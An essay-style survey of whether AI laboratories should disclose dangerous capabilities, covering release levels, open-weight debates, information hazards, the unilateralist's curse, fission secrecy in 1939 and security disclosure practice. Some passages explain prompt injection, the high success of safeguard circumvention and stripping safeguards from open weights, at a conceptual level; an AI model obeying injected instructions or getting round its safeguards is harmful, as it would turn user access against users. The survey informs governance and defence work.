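# Should dangerous AI capabilities be discussed openly? Open-source advocates, their critics and the evidence

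## What can be made public about a powerful AI system

A central question in AI governance is how much developers and researchers should reveal about the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A capability is dangerous if it could materially help someone cause serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making pathogens. Researchers in computer security and biology faced similar questions long before. The question became pressing for AI when models began to find software flaws that human experts had overlooked for years.

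A laboratory whose newest model can break into widely used software must decide what to tell the public. Given the source code of a popular web browser, such a model might find a flaw that nobody knew about and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of a victim's computer. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included a warning, test results and an outline of the method. It left out the details of flaws that nobody had yet patched, which were more than 99% of those found.

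### Six things the laboratory could release

The laboratory could release a warning that the capability exists, test results, its research methods, the specific flaws the model found, access to the model through a service, or the model's weights. This list runs roughly from least to most useful to an attacker.

A laboratory might warn the public in two sentences that its model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major browsers and that other models will probably follow. Attackers who read the warning learn that this is possible and perhaps worth trying with whatever model they have, but they get no flaw, technique or tool. Browser makers learn that they should expect more attacks and ship fixes faster. Neither group can check the claim, so both have to trust the laboratory.

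The laboratory would quantify its warning by publishing test results that show how many programs it tested, how often the model caused a crash, how often it gained full control, and what each attempt cost. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, graded crashes on a five-step scale that ends in complete takeover of the program. Defenders can use such figures to compare the model with its predecessor and plan accordingly, but attackers can also use them to learn which kinds of software were easiest to exploit.

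The laboratory's research methods include how it used the model and how it trained it, and publishing the training methods would help a rival more. The method of use can be simple. Anthropic's researchers put Mythos Preview in an isolated computing environment with a program's source code, asked it in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and had another copy of the model check the resulting report. A reader without a comparable model can do little with those instructions, whereas a rival with enough computing power could use the training methods to build the same capability. Sometimes, though, there is no special training method to withhold. The researchers report that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, which came out of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

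The specific flaws are the first item that an attacker could use on the day they are published. If the laboratory names the browser, the version and the faulty lines of code, a competent hacker can attack every user who has not installed a fix. That danger shrinks as more users install it, so the date of publication matters a great deal, and the laboratory can tell the browser's maker well before it tells everyone else.

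Access through a service lets people use the capability itself. The model stays on computers that the laboratory controls, and users send it requests through a chat application or through an API, which lets other software use the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse, monitor or withdraw use. In the example, a stranger with an account could ask the model to find flaws that the laboratory never looked for, in a different browser or in a hospital's records system.

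The stranger faces safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The laboratory might train the model to refuse requests for exploits, screen requests and answers with a separate filter, and close accounts with suspicious activity. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that people who try to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate. The laboratory could therefore restrict the service further, to vetted users such as the security teams of browser makers.

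The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has open weights when anyone can download those numbers, run the model and modify it, often without getting its training data or code. If a laboratory published the weights, attackers could use the model without an account, and the laboratory would have no record of their use. They could also retrain the model until it stopped refusing harmful requests, or delete the parts of the code that block harmful uses, and the laboratory could not recall the copies.

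This order is only rough. For a few weeks, an unrepaired flaw in a popular browser may be more useful to a criminal than an account with a service that refuses most hacking requests. Releasing one of the six items can also give away others, though usually not the other way round. A laboratory can publish its scores without giving anyone the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can run their own tests, search for flaws and rent the model out. A laboratory that publishes the weights therefore gains little by hiding its scores.

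### Open weights, open source and closed models

Open source is a stricter condition than open weights, although journalists and companies often describe any downloadable model as "open source". Open source means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a piece of software or an AI system. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition for software, has also published an Open Source AI Definition. Version 1.0 requires developers to permit use for any purpose and to supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot share, but they have to describe it.

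Most downloadable models fall short of this. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code. The Open Source Initiative objects that outsiders who receive only the weights cannot reproduce a model's development or trace where a bias entered it. Marcus similarly argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can run such a model and train it further, but cannot customise or investigate it nearly as much as they could an open-source one.

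For the laboratory with the browser-breaking model, the difference between open weights and open source probably matters more to auditors than to attackers. Someone who wants to break into browsers needs the weights and enough hardware to run them. They don't need the training data and code, which would only help them rebuild a model they already have, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. A licence that forbids hacking would not stop them. But researchers need the data and code to find out whether the model would have learned to write exploits without certain training data.

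*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI systems into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. These levels distinguish degrees of access to the service and the weights, but don't cover the release of warnings, scores, methods or flaws. Bengio and colleagues give a seven-level version and add that people often call the first four levels "closed", which range from a model that no outsider has ever used to a service through which customers can retrain a model for their own needs.

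Researchers and advocates disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, reject the choice between open and closed as a "false dichotomy", because the risks and benefits depend on which components a developer publishes. OpenForum Europe, a think tank in Brussels, argues in *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that users either have the freedoms to use, study, modify and distribute or they do not, and that talk of gradients blurs the test. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on the subject, includes both approaches, along with numerical scores. A yes-or-no test can settle whether a release deserves the name "open source", but how much the release helps someone break into a browser is a matter of degree, and the list of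 published components is more informative about that than the label.

### Where arguments about openness go wrong

Because "openness" can refer to any of the six items, people can defend one and believe they have defended another. For example, someone might argue that browser users deserve to know what risks they run, and conclude that the laboratory should publish its model's weights. The users' right to know supports publishing a warning, and perhaps test results. To justify publishing the weights, that person would also have to establish a separate factual claim, for instance that defenders with the model would repair browsers faster than attackers could break into them.

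Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, cites the security record of open-source software as an argument for open weights. A programmer can read a browser's code, find the faulty line and correct it. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, though outsiders can test how the model behaves. The comparison may still hold in part, but showing this requires evidence about AI models.

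Whether to release a system's weights is a separate question from whether to discuss its risks openly, though some people also treat the danger of releasing the weights as a reason for secrecy about everything. A person can believe that publishing the weights would arm criminals and still want the laboratory to announce the capability, publish its scores and report each flaw to the people who can fix it.

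A developer could also do the opposite and publish the weights of a model that can break into browsers without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities. That developer would be very open in terms of what people can download, but browser makers would have to discover the danger themselves, possibly after the first attacks.

### Taboo, company decision and law

People who say that a laboratory "should not publish" something often do not specify whether they want an informal taboo among researchers, a decision by a company, or a legal prohibition.

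A taboo is an unwritten rule that colleagues enforce through disapproval. A researcher who publicly posted an unpatched browser flaw might lose standing in the field, and perhaps job offers, even if they broke no law. Carlini and colleagues use the language of such a norm when they write that disclosing details of unpatched flaws would be "irresponsible", although Anthropic also has a written policy on the matter. A taboo can apply across companies and countries, but it does not restrain people who don't care what the field thinks of them, and there is no procedure for challenging it.

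A company's decision about releasing a model binds only that company, which can reverse it. Anthropic, for example, refused to release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Much of the literature on release assumes this kind of restraint. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers decide about their own products under Solaiman's levels, staged release and "structured access", in which a developer offers a capability through an interface so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. Under the MAIAM proposal, regulators would administer the tiers of access instead.

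A legal prohibition binds everyone within a jurisdiction, including companies that disagree with it. In July 2026 Washington was weighing tighter controls on advanced AI, according to The Indian Express. Fortune reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that executives including Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken out against a possible American ban on Chinese open models. An American statute could stop an American laboratory from publishing its weights, but it could not stop a developer in another country from publishing equivalent ones. Someone can also agree with the decision of the laboratory in the example to keep its weights private and still oppose a law that would force every other laboratory to do the same.

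### Two senses of open-source pressure

"Open-source pressure" sometimes means advocacy, which a laboratory can answer with reasons or ignore. Companies, researchers and campaigners urge developers to publish more and governments not to prevent it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the industry letter of July 2026 as an attempt to counter any inclination in the US government to ban or limit open-weight models. The Indian Express pointed out that open weights lower costs for startups, while companies that sell closed models have a financial incentive to keep their best ones exclusive.

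The other sense concerns competition. Once anyone can download a free model that can break into the same browser, the laboratory's refusal to publish its own protects browser users very little, even if nobody involved favours openness. How soon that happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, which Bengio and colleagues put at less than a year on prominent benchmarks in February 2026. If the same lag applied to hacking skill, withholding the weights would give browser makers less than a year of extra time. The lag in hacking may be different, because the estimate rests on an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one general score, and a model can lag by more or less in a single skill.

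A restricted rival model has less effect on what withholding achieves than a free one. According to Axios, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but it planned to give that model only to a small set of companies. A second restricted model ends the first developer's monopoly without making the capability available to everyone. As a free equivalent gets closer, the laboratory achieves less by withholding its weights, and browser makers need its warning more urgently.

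The main camps overlap. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla campaign for open weights, while the Open Source Initiative and OpenForum Europe insist on the full open-source standard. Many security engineers favour open discussion of flaws and tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their most advanced models closed, although OpenAI and Google, unlike Anthropic, had signed the July letter by early August. Seger and colleagues recommend against unrestricted release of the most capable models, and others want regulators to decide who gets access.

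## Information hazards and the case for silence

Many people who want a laboratory to keep its weights private still accept that it may warn the public. A stricter view holds that some true statements about AI do harm merely by spreading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gave this concern its usual vocabulary in *Information Hazards*, where he defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false claims, such as a laboratory's exaggeration of its model's hacking skill. Bostrom set out only to catalogue the hazards. He did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of the same information, so calling something an information hazard doesn't show that anyone should suppress it.

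### Data, ideas, templates and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. In AI, the clearest example is the weights of a model that can write working exploits, since anyone who copies the file gets that ability. A list of unpatched browser flaws with line numbers is also a data hazard.

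An idea hazard can do harm without such details. Bostrom writes that the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely demonstrating that something is possible can set others to work on it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its model o1 solved harder problems after it had learned to reason at length before answering. The company did not publish the training method, but by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model, R1. DeepSeek might have built R1 without OpenAI's announcement, but every competitor could see from it that the approach was worth the money.

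A template hazard arises when people copy an example. Bostrom has bad role models in mind, and he notes that firms also imitate one another's processes and structures. If newspapers describe how a criminal gang divided an attack among several AI agents, with one searching for flaws and another writing the exploits, other gangs could adopt the same arrangement. A developer that wins customers by publishing powerful weights without safety tests also sets a template.

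An attention hazard exists when drawing attention to already public ideas or data increases the risk. A government report that ranks the ways criminals could misuse AI may contain nothing new, but it saves a criminal the work of ranking them.

### Why a vague warning can be costly

An attacker has many options and does not know which will work. Suppose that one of a thousand programs has a serious flaw and that an attacker has time to examine ten. Choosing at random, the attacker has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. If a security company then warns that the flaw is in one of twenty programs used by hospitals, the chance rises to 50%, even though the company has published no technical details. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

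*We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the Tylenol poisonings as an example of an information hazard. For years anyone could have tampered with the capsules, but poisonings multiplied after the first ones made the news. The publicity also protected people, though. After seven people died in the Chicago area in 1982, the manufacturer recalled the capsules and drug companies adopted tamper-evident packaging. Silence might have prevented some copycat poisonings, but it would have left poisoned bottles on the shelves.

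AI agents may make hints more dangerous, because they can do much of the work of turning a hint into an exploit. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes a developer who tried this. Knowing only roughly what a flaw was about, the developer used AI agents to find the exploit and could have used it well before the public patch. This is one person's experience with one flaw, and it doesn't show how long the agents would have needed without the hint. If searching becomes easy enough for attackers to check all thousand programs, a hint saves them little work.

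Defenders can also use a hint, but some can do so much more easily than others. A browser maker that learns that models can now break into browsers knows which product to fix and can start at once. A hospital that hears that AI might help someone make a pathogen has no obvious next step. A vague warning therefore helps most when it reaches people who can act on it without further detail.

### The argument for silence

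The argument for keeping a piece of information secret has four premises:

1. The information is true, and someone could use it to cause harm.
2. The people who would misuse it do not already have it.
3. At least some of them would act on it.
4. Publishing it would not lead to any defence.

If all four premises hold, publication helps attackers and protects nobody. Advocates of silence can also rely on a weaker fourth premise, that publication helps defence less than it helps attack. But they then have to estimate both effects, and they can no longer rule out publication just by pointing to the danger.

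Whether information is usable depends on what it is and who receives it. A lone criminal, for example, can use an exploit but not a training method. People who want silence about "AI capabilities" in general therefore have to defend the first premise separately for scores, methods and exploits, and that premise is much weaker for scores.

The second premise has become harder to defend for software flaws. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) is part of an exchange on an open-source security mailing list. Earlier in that exchange, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could trivially discover any flaw found with a language model. He saw little point in keeping such flaws under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy while developers prepare a fix. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed.

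Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, the software engineer Jeff Kaufman reported a small test in which he showed three leading models a change to a program's code and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three identified it immediately when given the full record of the change. When given only the altered lines, one rated it certain to be a security patch, one likely and one unlikely. Kaufman ran each test once, without a control group, and warned readers against using the results to compare the models.

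However, attackers do not necessarily know everything that is publicly available. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* warns against the "typical mind fallacy", in this case an expert's assumption that other people must know what the expert knows. A technique published in an obscure conference paper may be unknown to nearly every criminal. The second premise is often true only for a while. Bostrom similarly suggests that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons technology beyond its enemy's level. If AI works the same way, secrecy delays attackers, and its value depends on what defenders do with the time.

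As for the third premise, criminals reliably exploit software flaws because they can make money through theft or ransom. Far fewer people want to start an epidemic, and most of them lack the patience or skill, but the premise requires only one who would succeed. A secret that one group in a thousand would misuse may still be worth keeping if that group could kill a million people, while the same odds would hardly justify hiding a flaw in a video game.

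### Flaws that nobody can fix

The fourth premise separates ordinary software flaws from the cases that most worry advocates of silence. Security researchers commonly practise coordinated disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. A participant in an online debate about publishing AI research pointed out that it is usually better to publicise a vulnerability if someone can repair it, but that this reasoning offers no guidance when the vulnerability is fundamentally unfixable. In that case, there is nobody to whom researchers can usefully report the flaw in private, and a publication deadline only determines when attackers learn of a permanent weakness.

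AI may produce such flaws in two ways. Someone might discover a simple method for removing the safeguards from open-weight models, and no patch would reach copies already downloaded. Or a model might find a weakness in something people cannot replace, such as the human immune system.

But people can sometimes protect themselves from a flaw that cannot be fixed. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. Companies ask researchers to report successful injections privately. But according to the essay, blocking one prompt achieves little because another appears, often on the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of security. Users can refuse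 to give the agent their passwords or access to their bank account if they know that anything it can do for them, it can also do for an attacker.

Nicholas Carlini, who led the assessment of Mythos Preview, discusses a second example in *Why I attack*. If someone broke AES, a cipher that protects a large part of the world's data, engineers could replace it in new software but could not protect encrypted files that strangers had already downloaded. Carlini concludes that the discoverer should go public quickly, perhaps after warning the most prominent targets. Most of the damage would already be unavoidable, and people would encrypt more files with a broken cipher every week the discovery stayed secret.

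In both examples people can reduce their exposure, by trusting an agent with less or by changing ciphers. The argument for silence holds only for a flaw that nobody can fix or avoid. A recipe for a contagious pathogen comes close, because people have to breathe. But a warning might still persuade governments to stockpile masks and improve ventilation. They could do that without seeing the recipe, which is a reason to publish the warning and withhold the recipe.

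### Weights and the DNA of a virus

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares publishing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match humans at most intellectual work, to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He argues that anyone who thinks it obviously unwise to share the sequence should think twice about publishing an AGI's algorithms and parameters. He was replying to people who see open code and weights as the solution to AGI's risks.

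Critics reply that, in practice, the answer to Bengio's question is already yes. The US National Institutes of Health hosts the genome of variola major, the virus that causes smallpox, in a public database. In the critics' view, Bengio's supporters must either argue that publishing the genome was a mistake or show that the AI material in question is more dangerous.

Some scientists think researchers have been reckless to publish so much about dangerous viruses, although they admit that most of their colleagues disagree. Nobody has used the published smallpox sequence in an attack, which is some evidence for the majority view but weak evidence about the future, because using a sequence takes less and less skill. Researchers synthesised infectious poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002, and in 2018 another team described the synthesis of horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox.

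The second option seems more promising for advocates of secrecy, at least for very capable models. Someone who downloads a viral genome still needs laboratory equipment, materials and skill to turn it into a virus. The weights of a capable model can be running on rented computers within hours of being downloaded, and the model supplies some of the skill. But smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, while the weights that anyone can download today have done nothing comparable. Bengio's comparison is about a system that could match human experts in all areas, so we can learn rather little from it about a model that can answer undergraduate biology questions.

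The genome also has defensive uses. Scientists use it to design diagnostic tests, and companies that synthesize DNA can check orders against the sequences of known pathogens. Defenders of open weights can claim similar benefits for research on models, but they have to show that those benefits depend on unrestricted downloads, since a developer could give researchers private access instead.

### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

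Physicists argued over a real case of this kind in early 1939, shortly before the Second World War. They knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, but not yet whether each split released more neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that a chain reaction would allow Nazi Germany to build a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying the same question, and raised the possibility of withholding results.

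Joliot-Curie's group found the extra neutrons and published the finding in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi found them too at Columbia University, and the physicists there agreed to delay their papers. When Szilard and his allies formally asked the Paris group to join them, Joliot-Curie refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because news of related American work had already reached the press. In April his group published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was somewhat too high, and the Columbia physicists then published too. The Paris results helped prompt physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg to write to German ministries that month about the possible uses of uranium, including explosives.

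Szilard was right that the information was usable and that people in Germany would act on it. His second premise was weaker, since several groups were making the same measurement independently. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who also noticed the extra neutrons in 1939. He vowed to tell nobody and assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, though a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in March 1940 was at least as important.

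Secrecy worked better after the war began. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee through which American journals held back papers on fission. Fermi also withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set back the German programme, which had other difficulties too. The 1940 arrangement improved on Szilard's first attempt because editors could enforce it and because the physicists whose papers mattered most by then had few doubts about whom they were keeping the results from.

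### The unilateralist's curse

A single laboratory in Paris ended the voluntary silence of 1939. Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each decides independently. Even if all members care only about the common good, the one who most overestimates the benefits will act, so the step will happen too often.

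Suppose that 20 groups have discovered the same dangerous method and that publishing it would in fact do more harm than good. Each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. Any one group is then 95% likely to stay silent, and the probability that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

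If N groups each err independently with probability p, the chance of at least one mistaken publication is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, that chance is about 23% with five groups and about 92% with fifty.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all 20 read the same papers and relied on the same adviser, they might all make the same mistake together, and the chance would stay near 5%. AI laboratories hire from the same universities and follow one another's work, so their true figure probably lies between 5% and the calculated one. The model also assumes good intentions, and a group that publishes for fame or money increases the risk.

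Bostrom and colleagues derive the error rate from the size of the harm. In their version, each group estimates the value of an action with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single group has about a 16% chance of mistakenly seeing a benefit. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Groups are less likely to make this mistake about a more harmful action, because their error would have to be larger.

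A group that understands this can correct for it without talking to anyone. It should ask what the action is probably worth assuming every other group has decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one of the paper's examples, a group that is the only one able to act should do so if its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each group if two could act, and to 1 if four could.

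Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations well, so they also propose that groups defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote. In the example with 20 groups, the chance that a majority errs is less than one in a billion if the errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that groups that pool their reasons before deciding may have to spread the information they are thinking of withholding. A group that can't safely consult the others can at least imagine how they would vote. American microbiologists had an easier task in 1974, because they could openly discuss the safety of a whole class of experiments. They suspended research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

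The unilateralist's curse can also keep useful information from being published. If 20 reviewers can each veto a useful warning, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, so their argument is a poor defence of letting one cautious person stop publication.

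*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history favours people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right level of boldness. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse affects only agents who ignore what they might learn from others' silence, although it is commonly thought to affect all agents.

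A laboratory's decision to act against the judgment of its peers is easier to defend when it can be reversed. A laboratory that wrongly stays silent can still speak later, but it cannot retrieve model weights once it has published them. Laboratories therefore have a stronger reason to defer to one another about publishing weights than about issuing warnings.

### What silence costs

Silence keeps information from defenders and voters as well as from attackers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that sharing what existing systems can and cannot do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI. He would share test tasks and results, and even small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results. He concedes that such information may attract more investment in AI, but thinks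 the benefits outweigh this. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, opposes secrecy at a much more advanced stage of AI development, arguing that it would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power.

A taboo can also damage the thinking of those who observe it. *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* makes this complaint about LessWrong, a forum where many participants worry that discussing certain ideas will speed up AI. The essay argues that people who avoid a risky idea often drop the whole line of thought, which slows discussion and introduces errors even on apparently unrelated subjects. It does not deny that some ideas are risky, and the harm from avoiding them is hard to measure. Newcomers are probably harmed most, because they do not know which questions others have already settled in private.

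Conspicuous secrecy can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Wartime silence about fission had a similar effect in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on it, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic could give rivals a similar clue. Withholding such work routinely, before any particular result seems dangerous, would avoid this but would also keep much harmless research unpublished.

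Outsiders also cannot check whether silence is justified. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier suspects that Anthropic benefited from hinting at capabilities without proving them, though he accepts that the underlying danger is real. A company can answer such suspicions by showing its evidence confidentially to independent reviewers. Nobody is in charge of an informal taboo, so nobody can do this for it, and anyone who thinks the taboo is too strict would have to break it to give an example.

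## Disclosure in computer security and the bugs that AI finds

Most computer security engineers distrust secrecy as a form of protection, and advocates of openness in AI often appeal to the engineers' experience. The distrust goes back to military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can easily change it. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle.

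The principle doesn't imply that hiding a design is useless. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that attackers may have a harder time if they must first work out how a system functions. They object to secrecy as the main protection. If an engineer leaks the design of a system that relies mainly on secrecy, its owners have to replace the whole system. The secrecy has also kept away outsiders who might have found its flaws earlier.

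Kerckhoffs wrote about how to design a system. Someone who finds a security flaw in software that millions of people already use has a different problem, because publishing it exposes all of them to attack at once.

### The quarrel over full disclosure

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two famous British locks in London, and locksmiths disagreed about whether anyone should discuss such weaknesses in public. Hobbs's side argued that burglars already knew more about locks than honest buyers did.

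Security researchers revived the argument in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where many practised full disclosure, publishing the details of a software flaw to everyone at once and as early as possible. Software companies objected. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that people who published exploit code had given blueprints to the people who wrote that year's worms.

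Bruce Schneier defended publication in a 2007 essay that called full disclosure "a damned good idea". In his account, companies used to ignore researchers who reported flaws privately, and sometimes threatened to sue them. When researchers announced a flaw without details, companies dismissed it as theoretical. They began to fix flaws reliably only after researchers published the full details. Schneier argued that a flaw mostly hurts a company's customers, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem worse. He thought the case for secrecy rested on two false assumptions, that attackers cannot find flaws on their own and that companies will spend money fixing flaws nobody has heard of.

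Most of the industry adopted a compromise called coordinated disclosure. Researchers first report a flaw to those who can fix it, usually with a deadline after which they publish whether or not it has been fixed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days the usual limit. The deadline preserves the pressure that Schneier wanted, because a company that ignores a report knows when its customers will read about the flaw.

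Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a case in which disclosure went roughly as planned. Project Zero already had an attack on Google's Pixel 9 phone that started with a flaw in the software for decoding Dolby audio. While adapting it to the Pixel 10, the researchers found that a driver for the phone's video chip let ordinary programs write directly into the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. By combining the flaws, they could take over the phone without its owner touching anything. They reported this in November 2025 to Google's Android team, which released a patch 71 days later, in February 2026, with 19 days left before the disclosure deadline. A full public demonstration followed, which could help other engineers look for similar mistakes.

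For those 71 days, Pixel 10 owners depended on nobody else having found the same flaws. Coordinated disclosure always involves this bet.

### What AI developers could learn from security

Hall and colleagues think AI developers could borrow three habits from the security community. One is writing down a threat model, which specifies the attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and the attacks it isn't designed to stop. AI researchers have worked on specifying what a system should withstand, but Hall and colleagues find much less work on specifying what it isn't designed to stop. For example, a developer might state that its filters should stop a curious teenager but not a professional who spends a week on them.

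Security practitioners also invite strangers to attack their systems. Software companies pay rewards for reported flaws, and the US standards agency NIST chooses ciphers through public competitions in which anyone may try to break the candidates. This openness took decades to establish, and companies still sometimes threaten researchers. According to Hall and colleagues, AI companies are repeating the early mistakes. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to redact their findings. A written disclosure process would protect people who report problems in good faith.

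Hall and colleagues also point to institutions that earn public trust, such as certification and regulation. Few people can check the encryption that protects their bank account or avoid using it, but experts who can examine it do so on everyone's behalf. AI is becoming similar to banking, since people can't opt out of an algorithm that a welfare office or police force has chosen.

Their main historical example is the attempt to anonymise personal data. Organisations once published records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, in the belief that nobody could identify the people in them. Critics doubted this from early on, but institutions changed their behaviour only after researchers identified people in the data. This supports publishing attacks as well as warnings. It also shows a limit of openness, because the organisations could not take back the data they had already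 released.

Hall and colleagues identify several differences between computer security and AI that limit the comparison. Engineers can usually separate a program's design from the private data it handles, whereas a model's training data shapes everything it does and may contain people's private information. It is also less clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model. If a model reproduces a passage it has memorised, the researcher might notify the developer, the owner of the text or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict. Developers also train models to score well on particular measures, and publishing those measures makes them easier to game, a problem for which Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security research.

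Hall and colleagues see only limited parallels between computer security and AI on misuse. Security researchers have long defended encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, although criminals use both, because dissidents and journalists need the same functions. Hall and colleagues add that security has no equivalent to the fear that spreading AI tools poses an existential risk.

These differences limit what Kerckhoffs's principle can support. A developer that protects a model with a secret filter is relying on obscurity, so the principle is a good reason to let outsiders test the filter. It offers much less support for publishing the weights of a model that can write exploits. Designers publish a cipher so that critics will make it safer for its users, but a hacking model mostly endangers people who don't use it, and finding flaws in the model wouldn't necessarily protect them. Hall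 and colleagues also draw on one profession's experience, much of which they describe as folklore with few written records, so their conclusions are better as advice on institutions than as a measurement of what openness achieves.

### When everyone has the same bug finder

Coordinated disclosure relies on nobody else finding a bug before it is fixed, and in 2026 AI made that less likely. The clearest case is the Linux kernel, which runs Android phones and most web servers. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* reported that the kernel's private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day by March 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most described real bugs, but researchers who ran the same tools on the same code kept sending in the same ones.

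Jeremy Stanley drew on similar experience when he raised doubts about embargoes on an open-source security mailing list in April. He coordinates the handling of flaws in large projects that already limited embargoes to 90 days, and he wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Jacob Bachmeyer replied that developers should consider flaws found by language models "already publicly known". Clemens Lang then said that independent groups were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said that other overwhelmed maintainers seemed to agree with Stanley.

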